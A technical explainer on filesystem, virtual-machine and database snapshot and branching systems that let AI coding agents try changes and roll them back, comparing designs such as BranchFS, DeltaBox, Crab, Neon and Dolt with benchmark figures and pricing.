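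BranchFS read a 50 MB file from start to finish at 1,655 MB per second, 19% of the native filesystem's 8,800. With passthrough, a Linux feature that lets the kernel read unmodified files directly instead of going through the BranchFS program, it reached 7,236 MB per second, or 82%. The native speed exceeds what a drive of this kind can deliver, so the file was probably already in memory. The gap should be smaller for data read from disk. Writing was slightly faster than on the native filesystem, but only because BranchFS ignores requests to force data onto the disk before a commit.

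A single large file is also an unusual workload for a coding agent. Installing packages creates thousands of small files, and each one needs several separate requests to the BranchFS program. Wang and Zheng did not measure this workload or how a long chain of branches affects lookups. They argue that the overhead matters little next to the 100 ms to 10 seconds an agent waits for each reply from its language model. That is plausible for editing code but less certain for a large build.

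BranchFS also fails to isolate some files. If a symbolic link in the project uses an absolute path to a file outside the branch, an agent that writes through the link changes the real file. Hard links turn into separate files when the agent changes them, and the delta layers can't hold sockets or device files.

In the same paper, Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux system call, `branch()`. It would start each attempt's processes inside that attempt's own branch and, when one attempt commits, end the other attempts' processes. They had not built it when they published, and planned a first prototype on Linux 6.19. BranchFS works without `branch()`, but on its own it does not stop processes that a losing attempt leaves running.

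### Later designs

Zhong and colleagues later built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem for one agent whose work a person reviews at the end. It covers the machine's whole file tree, so it also records changes outside the project. YoloFS stores the contents of changed files in numbered files and keeps a separate map in memory that links each path to its current content. Renaming a file changes only the map. A snapshot is a marker in a log of changes, and by default YoloFS takes one after every command. Lookups use only the current map, so they don't slow down as snapshots accumulate.

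In YoloFS, the agent can inspect what each command did and return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit the result to the real files. If a script adds an attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine, the change appears in the user's review even if the command looked harmless. YoloFS can also ask the user before a program reads a sensitive file, because restoring a snapshot can't undo a leak.

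The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, agents took the changes to be part of the task, though the user could still reject them before committing. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less often. The researchers designed both the filesystem and the test, and 11 tasks are too few to estimate how often an agent would catch such damage in ordinary work.

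Dong and colleagues kept OverlayFS and removed two of its limits. Their version, DeltaFS, can add or switch layers while the agent has files open, and it copies only the blocks that change instead of the whole file. In the code-repair runs they analysed, an average step changed about 0.005% of the data in the sandbox's files, so almost all the work of copying everything at each checkpoint would be wasted. They pair DeltaFS with a way of saving running processes, so a rollback returns files and memory to the same step.

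## Containers, microVMs and snapshots of a whole machine

Agents that run in the cloud usually get a whole machine to themselves, or something that looks like one from the inside. An agent can install packages there, start a web server and a database, and leave them running between commands. Many such machines share one physical server, so the provider has to isolate them from each other. A snapshot of the agent's files doesn't capture all of its work, because part of that work is in running programs.

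### What separates an agent from its neighbours

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory, disks and the network. Programs access these through system calls to the kernel. Cloud sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host machine. Linux gives them their own view of files, processes and the network, and limits the memory and processor time they use. But all containers on a server make their system calls to the same kernel. One vulnerability in that kernel can compromise every customer on the server, according to *Aquifer* (2026), which describes a system for restoring virtual machines quickly.

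An agent can also do damage by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to train and test its models. One agent there searched the text of every file on its machine, which triggered a kernel bug and crashed the kernel. Such a crash stops every container that shares the kernel.

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that receives the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so the agent's code reaches only a small part of the host kernel. Intercepting the calls slows down programs that make many of them, such as package installers.

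A microVM is a virtual machine with only the few virtual devices that server programs need. It has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization features keep its memory separate from the host's. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda service, is a widely used example. If an agent crashes the kernel of its microVM, only that machine stops. *Tide* (2026) reports that hosted agent platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B give each agent its own microVM, because one server runs agents for many customers. Programs have occasionally escaped from sandboxes, and a stronger boundary lowers that risk without removing it.

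| Sandbox | Kernel | Isolation | Main cost | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | Weakest | Little | Ordinary coding tasks |
| gVisor | A program in front of the host's kernel | Stronger | Slower system calls | Untrusted code in containers |
| MicroVM | Its own Linux kernel | Strong | More memory, slower start | Several customers on one server |
| Full virtual machine | Its own, for any operating system | Strong | The most memory and time | Android, graphics |

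A DeepSeek server can run up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. The servers have about 1.6 TB of memory on average, or about 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM at those limits. The isolation boundary probably explains only part of the difference, because DeepSeek uses microVMs for tasks such as operating a desktop, which need more memory anyway.

Each microVM also keeps its own copy of recently read files, even when hundreds of machines read the same ones. When Huang and colleagues made the microVMs share one copy on the host, peak memory use fell by 40%, but peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%.

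A microVM can start faster than a container. Dong and colleagues report that restoring a Firecracker machine from a snapshot takes 120 to 700 ms, while restarting a Docker container from a saved image takes 1 to 10 seconds. Fetching the software can take longer than either. When Huang and colleagues started 8,192 containers on ten machines, downloading every image in full held up container creation for the first 20 minutes, and the whole job took over an hour. The job took about 35 minutes when the containers fetched each part of an image as they needed it.

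### How a snapshot with memory works

Suppose the refund agent works in a microVM with 8 GB of memory. It has installed the shop's packages, started the web server and loaded 50,000 test orders into PostgreSQL, which took six minutes in all. The owner now wants to try three different fixes from this point.

The provider's software pauses the virtual processors so that nothing changes while it saves the machine's state. It saves the memory, the processors' registers and the state of the virtual devices, and takes a snapshot of the disk at the same instant. Then the original machine continues. To make a copy, the software creates a new microVM, loads the saved state into it and lets the processors continue from the next instruction. The web server is already running in the copy, so it doesn't have to start again. The owner can make three copies this way and skip the six minutes of preparation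 each time.

E2B, which rents out sandboxes, lets users snapshot them with a function called `create_snapshot()`. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), E2B briefly pauses the sandbox, saves its files, memory and running processes, then resumes it, and can start several sandboxes from one snapshot. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes E2B's snapshots as containing only files, but Dong and colleagues, who ran E2B's software on their own server, describe it as saving memory too.

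The pause grows with the amount of memory the software has to save. Dong and colleagues report that E2B's documentation gives a figure of about 4 seconds per GiB. At that rate, the refund agent's machine would stop for about half a minute.

A snapshot can also include memory without a virtual machine. Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots* explains how to freeze a gVisor sandbox on Google's cloud and later restore its files and memory. For ordinary containers, a Linux tool called CRIU freezes a group of processes, writes their memory and list of open files to disk, and can later rebuild the processes from them. In a test by Ang and colleagues, Podman, a program for running containers, took 8.84 seconds to save 1 GB of memory and files with CRIU. Their own prototype took 1.46 seconds, though they call the results preliminary.

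Linux can copy a single process much faster with `fork()`, a system call that makes a copy-on-write copy of the process's memory. *Aquifer* explains that this doesn't work for a microVM because each copy needs its own virtual processors, network card and disks, so the host has to build a new machine before it can load any memory. TClone, the system for forking an agent's desktop, adds a module to the Linux kernel so that whole containers can share memory copy-on-write. *TimeTravelContainer* reports that TClone makes a copy 3.4 times faster than CRIU does.

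Some products use "snapshot" to mean a copy of the disk alone. DeepSeek's `pack_diff`, for example, saves the changes to a sandbox's disk, so a new sandbox can start with the right packages but without the old one's running programs. An owner can test whether a provider's snapshots include running programs by starting a server, taking a snapshot, restoring it and checking whether the server still responds.

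### Why files and processes must match

Suppose the shop's web server reads the tax rate from `tax.json` when it starts. At the time of the snapshot, the rate is 20%. The agent changes it to 5%, restarts the server and then decides to undo the change.

| What the agent restores | Rate in `tax.json` | Rate the server uses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% |
| Files only | 20% | 5% |
| Processes only | 5% | 20% |
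| Both | 20% | 20% |

If the agent restores only the files, its tests get a tax rate that no longer appears in the project. If it restores only the processes, everything seems fine until the next restart, when the rate drops to 5%.

A database can suffer worse damage. PostgreSQL keeps recently used pages in memory and writes changed ones to disk later. If someone replaces its files with older copies while it is running, it can write newer pages among the older ones and corrupt the tables.

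Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured how often such mismatches matter. They took 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench that an agent had already solved, made the sandbox crash once at a random point in each, and tried three ways of recovering:

| Recovery method | Tasks solved with a live model | Tasks solved when replaying recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the conversation only | 28% | 6% |
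| Restore the conversation and files | 34% | 48% |
| Start the task again | 100% | 100% |

Starting again lost all earlier work and, with a live model, raised the median time by 55%. Restoring the files helped less with a live model than in the replay. Wu and colleagues explain that an agent may notice something missing and try to repair it, which can take the task further off course.

In a later test, restoring the conversation and files was enough for all 100 tasks from SWE-bench, where an agent fixes a bug and only the final code counts. Those agents rarely left programs running. For a small code fix, a file checkpoint may be enough, but an agent setting up a server or a database also needs its processes restored.

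### DeltaBox: restoring in two milliseconds

Half a second per restore matters a great deal in a tree search, where the agent repeatedly returns to earlier states, but hardly matters to someone who rolls back once a day. Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox, which uses their DeltaFS filesystem, is for workloads like tree search.

DeltaBox runs inside a Firecracker microVM and takes a checkpoint after the agent finishes an action, while it waits for the language model's reply. DeltaFS adds a new layer for later file changes. At the same time, `fork()` copies the agent's process, and the copy stays frozen in memory as a template. CRIU then writes the changed memory to disk in the background, in case DeltaBox has to discard the template.

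To return to an earlier state, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches DeltaFS to the old layers and forks a new process from the template. The new process receives no commands until its files and memory are ready.

The researchers compared DeltaBox with five alternatives by replaying code-repair searches from SWE-bench, each with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. CubeSandbox is a microVM system from Tencent.

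| Method | Average checkpoint | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| CRIU, with copies of the files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Firecracker's incremental memory snapshots, with disk snapshots | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Copy the files and repeat every earlier command | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

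DeltaBox's 11 ms added no delay in these tests because the agent was waiting for the model anyway. Checkpoints and restores took 1% to 2% of the total time with DeltaBox, 41.5% with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox.

DeltaBox is faster partly because it restores less. E2B and CubeSandbox restore a whole machine and then wait for the agent's program inside it to respond, whereas DeltaBox replaces one process in a machine that is already running. DeltaBox's branches all share that machine's kernel and every file outside the project folder. If one attempt installs a system-wide package, it appears in the other attempts too, and a rollback doesn't remove it. Restoring those files as well would require using one of the slower methods or extending DeltaBox to cover them.

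The two-millisecond restore also requires the agent to be a single thread with no other programs running under it. If the agent has left a web server running, DeltaBox uses the CRIU copy instead. That took 9.3 ms on average in the same code-repair runs, but would probably take longer for a server with a full database.

Templates also use memory. Without a limit, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates and delete those the search can no longer reach.

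Small checkpoints can still be slow. *RippleCP* (2026), which studies when a checkpoint is worth making, uses checkpoints that contain only files and a record of the conversation. They averaged 14 MB but took 4.4 seconds to create and 9.7 seconds to restore.

### Crab: fewer checkpoints

Many of an agent's actions leave nothing new to save. Daytona, which also provides agent sandboxes, gives the example of an agent that searches the code and then upgrades a package. The search changes nothing, so a checkpoint after it would duplicate the previous one.

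Wu and colleagues built Crab to skip these. Shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict, made up 60% of the tool calls they recorded, so Crab checks what actually changed. A small monitor in the host's kernel records which files, processes and memory pages have changed since the last checkpoint, and Crab ignores most changes that have already disappeared, such as a process that started and ended. It then saves the files, the processes, both or neither.

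Crab makes checkpoints while the agent waits for the language model. If the reply arrives first, Crab holds it until the checkpoint is complete, so the agent can't act before its last step is saved. With Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, Crab saved nothing after 87% of turns, only files after 5% and a full checkpoint after 8%. The researchers also labelled 2,063 turns from another agent's runs by hand and found no change that Crab had missed.

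Skipping checkpoints matters most when many agents share a server, because they compete for its disk. A file snapshot took at most 22 ms in tests, but 64 sandboxes saving 1 GB of process memory each at the same time took 47 seconds. With 96 sandboxes on one server, a full checkpoint after every turn made Claude Code's tasks take 3.78 times as long, which was slower than restarting crashed tasks from the beginning. Crab recovered every task and added at most 1.9% to the time of a run without crashes or checkpoints. The tests replayed recorded sessions of tasks that the agents could solve, so they measure the time checkpoints add well but don't show how live agents would behave after a crash.

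When the agent's program runs inside the sandbox, its memory changes at every turn, so Crab doesn't count those changes. After a crash, the restored agent may therefore be several turns behind its files. Crab then gives it the recorded replies for those turns, without running the commands again, until it catches up.

An agent could use the same machinery to correct its own mistakes. In one recorded task, an agent trying to start a virtual machine lost about three minutes because it couldn't stop a process that was blocking a port. Wu and colleagues estimate that a rollback tool would have cut the task from 434 to 307 seconds. Their estimate counts each clean-up as a one-second rollback, which assumes that the agent would have used the tool at the right moments.

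DeltaBox has an optional rule with a similar purpose. It skips the memory checkpoint if every part of a command is on a list of read-only commands, such as `cat` and `grep`. This applied to 77% of checkpoints. The rule needs no monitor, but a restore has to repeat the skipped commands, and any command not on the list gets a full checkpoint.

Planarian instead makes each checkpoint smaller by saving only the memory that has changed since the previous one, even after a rollback. Guo and colleagues found these snapshots ten times faster than full ones in a search over system administration tasks. DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026) describes a common interface from Columbia University that lets an agent program use different checkpoint systems without changes to the program.

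### Faults in copied machines

Programmers normally assume that a program runs once and that time moves forward steadily. Copying or restoring the program's memory breaks both assumptions and causes faults that a freshly started machine doesn't have.

**Repeated random numbers.** Most programs calculate random numbers from a state in memory. If the owner starts three copies of the shop from a snapshot taken after Python's `random` module has set that state, all three produce the same next number. They may create the same discount code or test the refund fix on the same "random" sample of orders, in which case three passing tests confirm no more than one would. Repeated passwords or keys are a security problem. Newer Linux kernels can detect that their virtual machine is a copy and refresh their own random state, but a program that keeps its own state has to refresh it separately.

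**Duplicated identifiers.** The copies also start with the same machine name, machine ID and network address. If the shop's background program registered with a job queue as `worker-7` before the snapshot, all the copies use that name. The queue may then send a job to the wrong copy or count a job as finished while another copy is still working on it. Each copy needs new identifiers before its programs resume, or a separate network where the old ones can't clash.

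**Stale clocks.** If the owner pauses a machine at 18:00 on Friday and resumes it at 9:00 on Monday, its clock may be 63 hours slow until something corrects it. Meanwhile, new orders get Friday's date, and the shop may accept a login that expired on Saturday. Correcting the clock may then set off all the timers that were due over the weekend at the same time.

A restored program may still have a network connection in memory that the other side closed long ago. The shop's first query to a remote database then fails or hangs until it times out. If several copies resume with the same open connection, the remote server receives conflicting messages that all appear to come from one client. When Dong and colleagues forked agent processes, the copies inherited half-open connections, as well as locks held by threads that `fork()` doesn't copy. DeltaBox avoids this by keeping connections to the language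 model in a separate process that it neither saves nor forks.

Programs can handle most of these faults if they are notified of the restore. A script that runs before the agent continues can set the clock, assign new identifiers, reseed the random number generators and reopen connections. It can't determine whether a request that was in progress at the snapshot had already succeeded, so retrying it may repeat the action.

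### Storage, idle time and preparation

A full memory snapshot can take up as much space as the memory itself. In Dong and colleagues' runs, an average step changed about 12% of the process memory. For a process with 1 GB of memory, 30 full checkpoints need 30 GB. If 29 of them store only the changes, the total is

1 GB + 29 × 0.122 GB ≈ 4.5 GB.

The saving makes restores slower, because each one has to combine a chain of checkpoints and takes longer as the chain grows. DeltaBox merges old checkpoints in the background. Keeping every snapshot can also preserve passwords that were in memory or on disk, and some providers limit the owner's ability to delete snapshots. According to Crabbox, a tool for working on rented cloud machines, users can't delete Cloudflare's container snapshots, which expire 30 days after their creation or last restore.

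Snapshots can save money when an agent is idle, because it uses hardly any processor time but still occupies memory. Cortex's *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes* describes how the company's engineers save an idle sandbox, shut it down and restore it when the user comes back. Huang and colleagues do the same with microVMs when a training job stops, but they freeze containers in place and move their memory to disk.

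This is worthwhile only if the wait is long enough. In Wu and colleagues' recordings, Claude Code typically waited about three seconds for the model's reply, which is too short to save and restore 8 GB of memory. If the owner goes home for the night, even half a minute for each operation is short by comparison.

A prepared snapshot also goes out of date when the shop's packages or database structure change. Someone then has to start a fresh machine, repeat the six minutes of preparation and save a new snapshot. Fast copying doesn't remove this work. Dong and colleagues report that ZeroBoot, which copies virtual machines from a fixed template in under a millisecond, needs about 15 seconds to save a new template.

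## Database branches

Live databases usually run on a separate server or a hosted service, so a snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't include them, and many are too large to load into every sandbox. The agent therefore needs a database branch. Transactions, an older way to try changes and undo them, are faster than any branch but too limited for most agent tasks.

### Why a transaction is not enough

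A transaction groups statements so that either all of them take effect or none do. The agent runs `BEGIN`, makes its changes, and then runs `COMMIT` to keep them or `ROLLBACK` to discard them. A savepoint marks a point inside a transaction that the agent can roll back to while keeping the changes it made before that point.

Suppose the loyalty agent opens a transaction on the shop's live PostgreSQL database at 9:00, adds the `tier` column, and tries different thresholds until 15:00. PostgreSQL locks the customer table when the agent adds the column and holds the lock until the transaction ends, so the shop can't read its customer records for six hours.

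An agent that changed only a few rows would block less, but it would still hold up the clean-up of old data. When a program updates a row, PostgreSQL writes a new version and keeps the old one for any transaction that may still need it. A background process later removes the versions that nobody needs. Ang and colleagues point out in their work on BranchBench that a long transaction prevents this. If the shop updates ten stock counts a second, six hours leave

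10 × 60 × 60 × 6 = 216,000

old row versions in the tables, where they take up space and slow down queries.

A transaction also can't hold two alternatives at once. If the agent has filled the column using one set of thresholds, trying another means returning to the savepoint, which erases the first attempt. The changes are visible only to the connection that made them, so the shop's web server, which has its own connections, can't run tests against the new column. If the agent's connection drops, PostgreSQL rolls back all six hours of work.

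Transactions suit short trials that the agent runs and immediately discards. In Ang and colleagues' tests, they were the fastest way to start a trial and the only method whose overhead didn't grow with the number of trials running at once.

A full copy of the database avoids all these limits, but copying 100 GB for each task is slow. PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database copy-on-write if its files are on a suitable filesystem, such as XFS or Btrfs. But the clone has to stay on the same server, and PostgreSQL can make it only while nobody is connected to the original, so the shop would have to go offline every time an agent needed a copy.

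### Copying blocks beneath the database

Three designs avoid both the copying and the downtime. They differ in what happens when the refund agent forks the shop's database, sets the status of order 4817 to `refunded` on its branch, and then reads the order back.

Xata and Tiger Data, two companies that host PostgreSQL, implement copy-on-write in the storage beneath the database. This kind of storage divides data into blocks of 4 to 64 kB. On Xata, each branch has an index that lists where its blocks are, and at first every entry points to one of the parent's blocks.

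For the write, PostgreSQL changes the 8 kB page that contains order 4817 in memory and later writes it to disk as usual. Because the branch shares the block that holds this page with its parent, the storage service writes a new block with the change and updates the branch's index. For the read, the service looks up the block in the same index and returns the new one.

PostgreSQL needs no modification because the storage service handles branching. However, the service has no information about pages or rows, so with 64 kB blocks, a change to one 8 kB page copies eight times as much data as necessary. Each new branch also needs its own PostgreSQL instance and new connections, and starting the instance and opening the connections takes far longer than setting up the index.

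### Rebuilding pages from the log

PostgreSQL records every change in a write-ahead log before it writes the changed pages to disk, so that it can recover after a crash. Neon keeps this log as the main record of the data and rebuilds pages from it when a branch needs them.

Databricks' Lakebase uses the same engine as Neon. Databricks announced in May 2025 that it would buy Neon (Gilbane, *Databricks to acquire Neon*, 2025), and Neon now calls its own database "Lakebase Postgres". Lakebase and Neon are still separate products with their own prices. *Lakebase* (Dange, Dragus and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engine works.

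When the refund agent updates order 4817, PostgreSQL changes the page in its local cache and sends a log record to three servers called Safekeepers. The change is safe once two of the three have written the record to disk. Another server, the Pageserver, then receives the record and stores it under the agent's branch without copying the page.

When the agent reads the order, PostgreSQL first checks its cache, which held the right page more than 98.5% of the time in Dange and colleagues' evaluations. If the page isn't there, PostgreSQL requests it from the Pageserver as of a given log position. The Pageserver finds the latest full image of the page before that position and applies the later records up to that position. If the branch lacks some of this data, the Pageserver searches the parent's history, but only up to the fork point.

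For example, suppose the agent's branch forks at log position 1,000:

| Log position | Written on | Content | Part of the branch's page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Live database | Full image of the page | Yes |
| 950 | Live database | Order 4817 changes to "paid" | Yes |
| 1,010 | Branch | The agent changes it to "refunded" | Yes |
| 1,020 | Live database | The customer changes the delivery address | No |

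If the transaction for a customer's order was still open at position 1,000, the branch treats it as aborted, so the branch never contains half an order.

Creating a branch takes the same time for a database of any size, because the system writes only a small file with the parent's identity and the fork point. Reads can be slower on deeply nested branches, because the Pageserver may have to search every ancestor for a page. Dange and colleagues found production databases with more than 500 branches in their hierarchy. They recommend detaching a branch that its owner wants to keep. The system then copies the ancestors' data to it in the background.

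The history needs space too. Dange and colleagues compare the total storage with the current size of the data and give the ratio as roughly

1 + *R* + *W* × *P* / *N*,

where *N* is the size of the data, *W* is the amount of log written per day, *P* is the number of days for which the service keeps history, and *R* covers old history that the service has not yet cleaned up. If the shop has 100 GB of data, writes 20 GB of log a day and keeps 30 days of history, the last term alone is 6. Databricks observes a ratio of about 7 across its production databases. Dange and colleagues consider this an overestimate of the overhead, because customers ask for the history and pay for it.

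A long-lived branch can add to the total because the service has to keep the parent's old pages while the branch depends on them. Like a long transaction, it delays the clean-up of old data, but that data stays in the storage service rather than in the tables that the live shop searches for every order.

### Storing tables as a tree of hashes

Dolt, a database modelled on version control, stores each table as a tree. The leaves contain rows, and each node above them contains the hashes of the nodes below it. A hash is a short code computed from a node's content, so changing the content changes the hash. A branch points to one root, much as a git branch points to one commit.

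Suppose the shop has a million orders and each node has 100 entries. The tree then has 10,000 leaves, 100 nodes above them and one root. When the agent changes order 4817, Dolt writes a new leaf. The node above has to contain the new leaf's hash, so Dolt writes a new version of that node and then of the root. Finally, it moves the branch's pointer to the new root. The branch now has three nodes of its own and shares the other 10,098 with the live data.

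To read the order, Dolt starts at the branch's root and follows the hashes down through three nodes. Comparing the branch with its parent takes just as few steps, because everything beneath two matching hashes is identical and Dolt can skip it to reach the leaf that differs. Of the systems in BranchBench, Ang and colleagues credit only Dolt with full built-in support for comparing and merging branches. On Lakebase, the owner has to apply tested changes to the parent with ordinary migration scripts.

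The tree slows other work, such as queries that read many rows, which have to follow hashes to nodes scattered across the disk. Dolt also needs its own storage engine, so an owner can't simply add this kind of branching to an existing PostgreSQL server.

*Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes another approach for databases that run inside a web browser, in which a branch is a timestamp in a log of row versions. The software is an early preview.

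### BranchBench: the workloads

Ang and colleagues built BranchBench to find out how these systems cope with agents that make many branches. Each step forks, changes and evaluates a branch, which the researchers call the branch-mutate-evaluate loop, and some steps end by deleting the branch. The five workloads repeat this loop with different numbers and arrangements of branches:

- Software development. Five agents add features at the same time, such as the loyalty tiers. Each step makes one schema change and one data change and then runs two queries.
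- Failure reproduction. One of 1,000 recorded transactions has left an order with the wrong number of items. The agent forks a healthy copy, replays the first 500 transactions and checks for the fault. If it appears, the agent discards the branch and tries the first 250. Halving the range each time takes about log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 branches.
- Data cleaning. Ten workers try different repairs for missing balances and implausible payments, and then compare the results across branches.
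- Monte Carlo tree search. The agent looks for the cheapest way to assign orders to warehouses. It repeatedly picks a promising partial plan, forks it, assigns one more order, and estimates the final cost by filling in the rest quickly. The tree can be 25 levels deep.
- Simulation. A thousand branches each simulate a month of orders to estimate how often items will run out.

The researchers tested Neon, Xata, Tiger Data, DoltgreSQL (the PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt), and PostgreSQL 18's built-in transactions and copy-on-write clones. They gave each workload two hours. DAPLab, the group behind the benchmark, says the experiments took place in March.

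| Workload | Steps | Neon | DoltgreSQL | Tiger Data | PostgreSQL transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | Completed | Partial | Unable to run |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | Completed | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | Completed | 16 | Unable to run |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 | Partial | Unable to run |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unfinished | Failed | Completed |

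No system completed all five workloads. PostgreSQL's clones had the same results as its transactions, because both can handle only workloads that discard each branch immediately after testing it. Xata completed none, but the company disabled the researchers' access during the experiments, so this result is weak evidence about its design. Tiger Data's branches ran queries quickly once created, but creating them was slow, and the service's undocumented request limits stopped several workloads.

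### What the speed comparison shows

Neon's and DoltgreSQL's scores can't be compared as speeds, because the two systems hit different limits. Neon runs a separate copy of PostgreSQL, with its own processors and memory, for each active branch, and its service allowed only 20 active branches at a time. When a step couldn't get a branch, the benchmark counted it as failed and moved on. DAPLab notes that Neon documents the 20-branch cap as a soft limit, so Neon's 33 steps in the tree search mainly reflect a quota. DoltgreSQL could create all the branches it needed but ran out of time because its reads became slow.

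To compare speeds, the researchers used a smaller version that both systems could finish. Neon took up to 25 times as long as DoltgreSQL to create a branch and up to 1,500 times as long to switch to another one. DoltgreSQL's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's, according to the paper's introduction, though the detailed results give a range of 2 to 4,000.

The researchers couldn't get Neon to work on their own machine, so they used the hosted service, while DoltgreSQL ran on a server they controlled, with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. Neon's times for creating and switching branches therefore include the time for network requests and for starting a new compute instance. The network also made Neon slower than DoltgreSQL at reading single rows, though DoltgreSQL was slower on queries that read a range of rows.

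Ang and colleagues attribute the slow reads to a tree that grows with every branch and change, but another of their tests suggests that this is only part of the explanation. With only one branch in use, adding idle branches didn't slow down reads on either system. With many in use at once, DoltgreSQL's total throughput stopped growing at four branches because they all shared one server. Neon's kept growing almost in proportion to the number of branches because each had its own compute. A larger server would probably have helped DoltgreSQL, and the owner of a Neon database pays for the extra computes.

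As with restoring a whole machine, the delay in switching matters mainly in a tree search. A search that switches 1,000 times would spend 25 minutes switching on a system that takes 1.5 seconds per switch, compared with one second on a system that takes 1 ms.

Storage use varies just as much with the task. Neon used far more space than DoltgreSQL for software development but far less for data cleaning (4.7 MB compared with 94.1 MB). The data-cleaning steps add a column with a default value, which PostgreSQL records once but DoltgreSQL writes into every row. DoltgreSQL also keeps the history of deleted branches, so it used 63.6 MB for failure reproduction, where Neon reported no extra storage.

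BranchBench runs a single task on a database that nobody else is using, so it can't show whether fifty busy branches would slow down the shop's live orders. Separate computes help, but Lakebase keeps a project's branches on the same Pageservers. A branch that reads a whole table for the first time could still compete with the live shop for those Pageservers.

None of these systems can run a single query across several branches, so an agent comparing ten cleaned-up versions of the customer table has to query each branch separately and combine the answers itself.

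Neon's design looks better for a team that gives each coding agent one branch and runs heavy tests on it, and 20 active branches may be enough. DoltgreSQL suits an agent that makes hundreds of small changes and checks a few rows after each. DAPLab acknowledges that production workloads don't yet strain databases this much, so the benchmark is more a forecast than a description of current use.

### What the vendors counted

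Gilbane reported that when Databricks announced its purchase of Neon, it cited internal telemetry showing that AI agents had created over 80% of the databases on the service. This figure doesn't measure how many of those databases were still in use, how much data they held, or how many branches agents made.

The announcement also didn't define "agent". CRN's *Databricks $1B Neon Buy To Build World’s ‘Best Postgres’ Tech, CEOs Explain* quotes Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, as saying that four in five databases were "spun up by code, not humans". That category is much wider than agents, because it includes ordinary scripts, such as one that creates a test database every night.

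Even if the classification is right, the count is hard to interpret. Neon's *Build versioning / checkpoints for your agent* explains that many platforms create a separate project for every user or every generated application. If someone asks an app builder for a recipe site, tries it for a minute and leaves, the builder may have added one database to the agents' total, just as the shop's database, with years of orders, would add one to the humans' total.

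Dange and colleagues give a similar figure for Lakebase in 2026, where agents create roughly four times as many databases as people do, or about 80% of the total. They also show that many database instances run for less than ten seconds. Together, these figures are good evidence that software now creates most databases on these services, but not that agents do most of the work in them.

The claim that agents at Neon made 20 times more branches and 50 times more rollbacks than humans is less well supported. Liu and colleagues state it in one sentence, citing Neon's website but giving no method, period or sample size. One of them, Matei Zaharia, also co-wrote the Lakebase paper, so the figures may come from inside the company, but readers can't check them.

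It is unclear whether agents made 20 times more branches than people in total or per agent. A higher total may only mean that there were more agents than people, while a higher rate per agent on similar tasks would show that agents work differently. "Rollback" is also unclear. It could mean returning a branch to an earlier state, or it could include the ordinary `ROLLBACK` after a failed statement, which an agent that guesses at column names would trigger often. The figures are consistent with the idea that agents explore more than people do, but they are too vague for planning how many branches a team will need.

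Neon's speed claim is easier to test. Neon states that creating a branch takes "only milliseconds" whatever the size of the database, and that "No other Postgres provider does this." The part about size agrees with the design, because creating a branch writes only a small file. But the agent can't use the branch until a compute is running. Dange and colleagues list the steps of starting one:

Startup takes about 260 ms: 100 ms to fetch the start-up files, 5 ms to synchronize the Safekeepers, 150 ms to start PostgreSQL, and under 5 ms to configure it.

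At least 95% of starts in production took less than half a second. This speed depends on a pool of virtual machines that Databricks keeps ready. Without the pool, a start can take several minutes.

The claim to be the only provider is wrong if it refers to copy-on-write branching, since Xata and Tiger Data also create PostgreSQL branches without copying the data. It has more support if it refers to speed, since Xata and Tiger Data took orders of magnitude longer than the other systems in BranchBench to create and connect to a branch. Ang and colleagues also report in *Agentic Data Environments* that many of the systems they tested needed seconds or minutes to allocate a branch.

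### Limits and prices

Neon sets separate limits on branches, computes and history. One compute unit has about 4 GB of memory, and an agent's branch can run on a quarter of a unit.

| | Free | Launch | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches included per project | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Each extra branch | Not available | $1.50 a month | $1.50 a month |
| One compute unit for one hour | 100 hours per project included | $0.106 | $0.222 |
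| Compute stops when idle | After 5 minutes | After 5 minutes, or never | After 1 minute or more, or never |
| 1 GB of storage for a month | 1 GB per project included | $0.35 | $0.35 |
| History | 6 hours | Up to 7 days | Up to 30 days |
| Manual snapshots per project | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Paid Neon projects can have up to 5,000 branches, but the number that can run at once is a separate limit, and that was the obstacle that stopped Neon in the tree search.

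Most of the cost of a busy branch comes from its compute. Suppose the refund agent uses an extra branch on the Launch plan for two hours, with a quarter of a compute unit:

0.25 × 2 × $0.106 + 2 × $0.002 ≈ $0.06.

The 164 MB of changed data from the earlier example would add much less than a cent. If the owner forgets to delete the branch but its compute stops when idle, a month costs about $1.56, nearly all of it the fee for an extra branch. If the agent leaves a test server running that queries the database every minute, the compute never becomes idle and adds 0.25 × 730 × $0.106 ≈ $19 a month. A hundred forgotten branches with such servers would cost about $2,000 a month.

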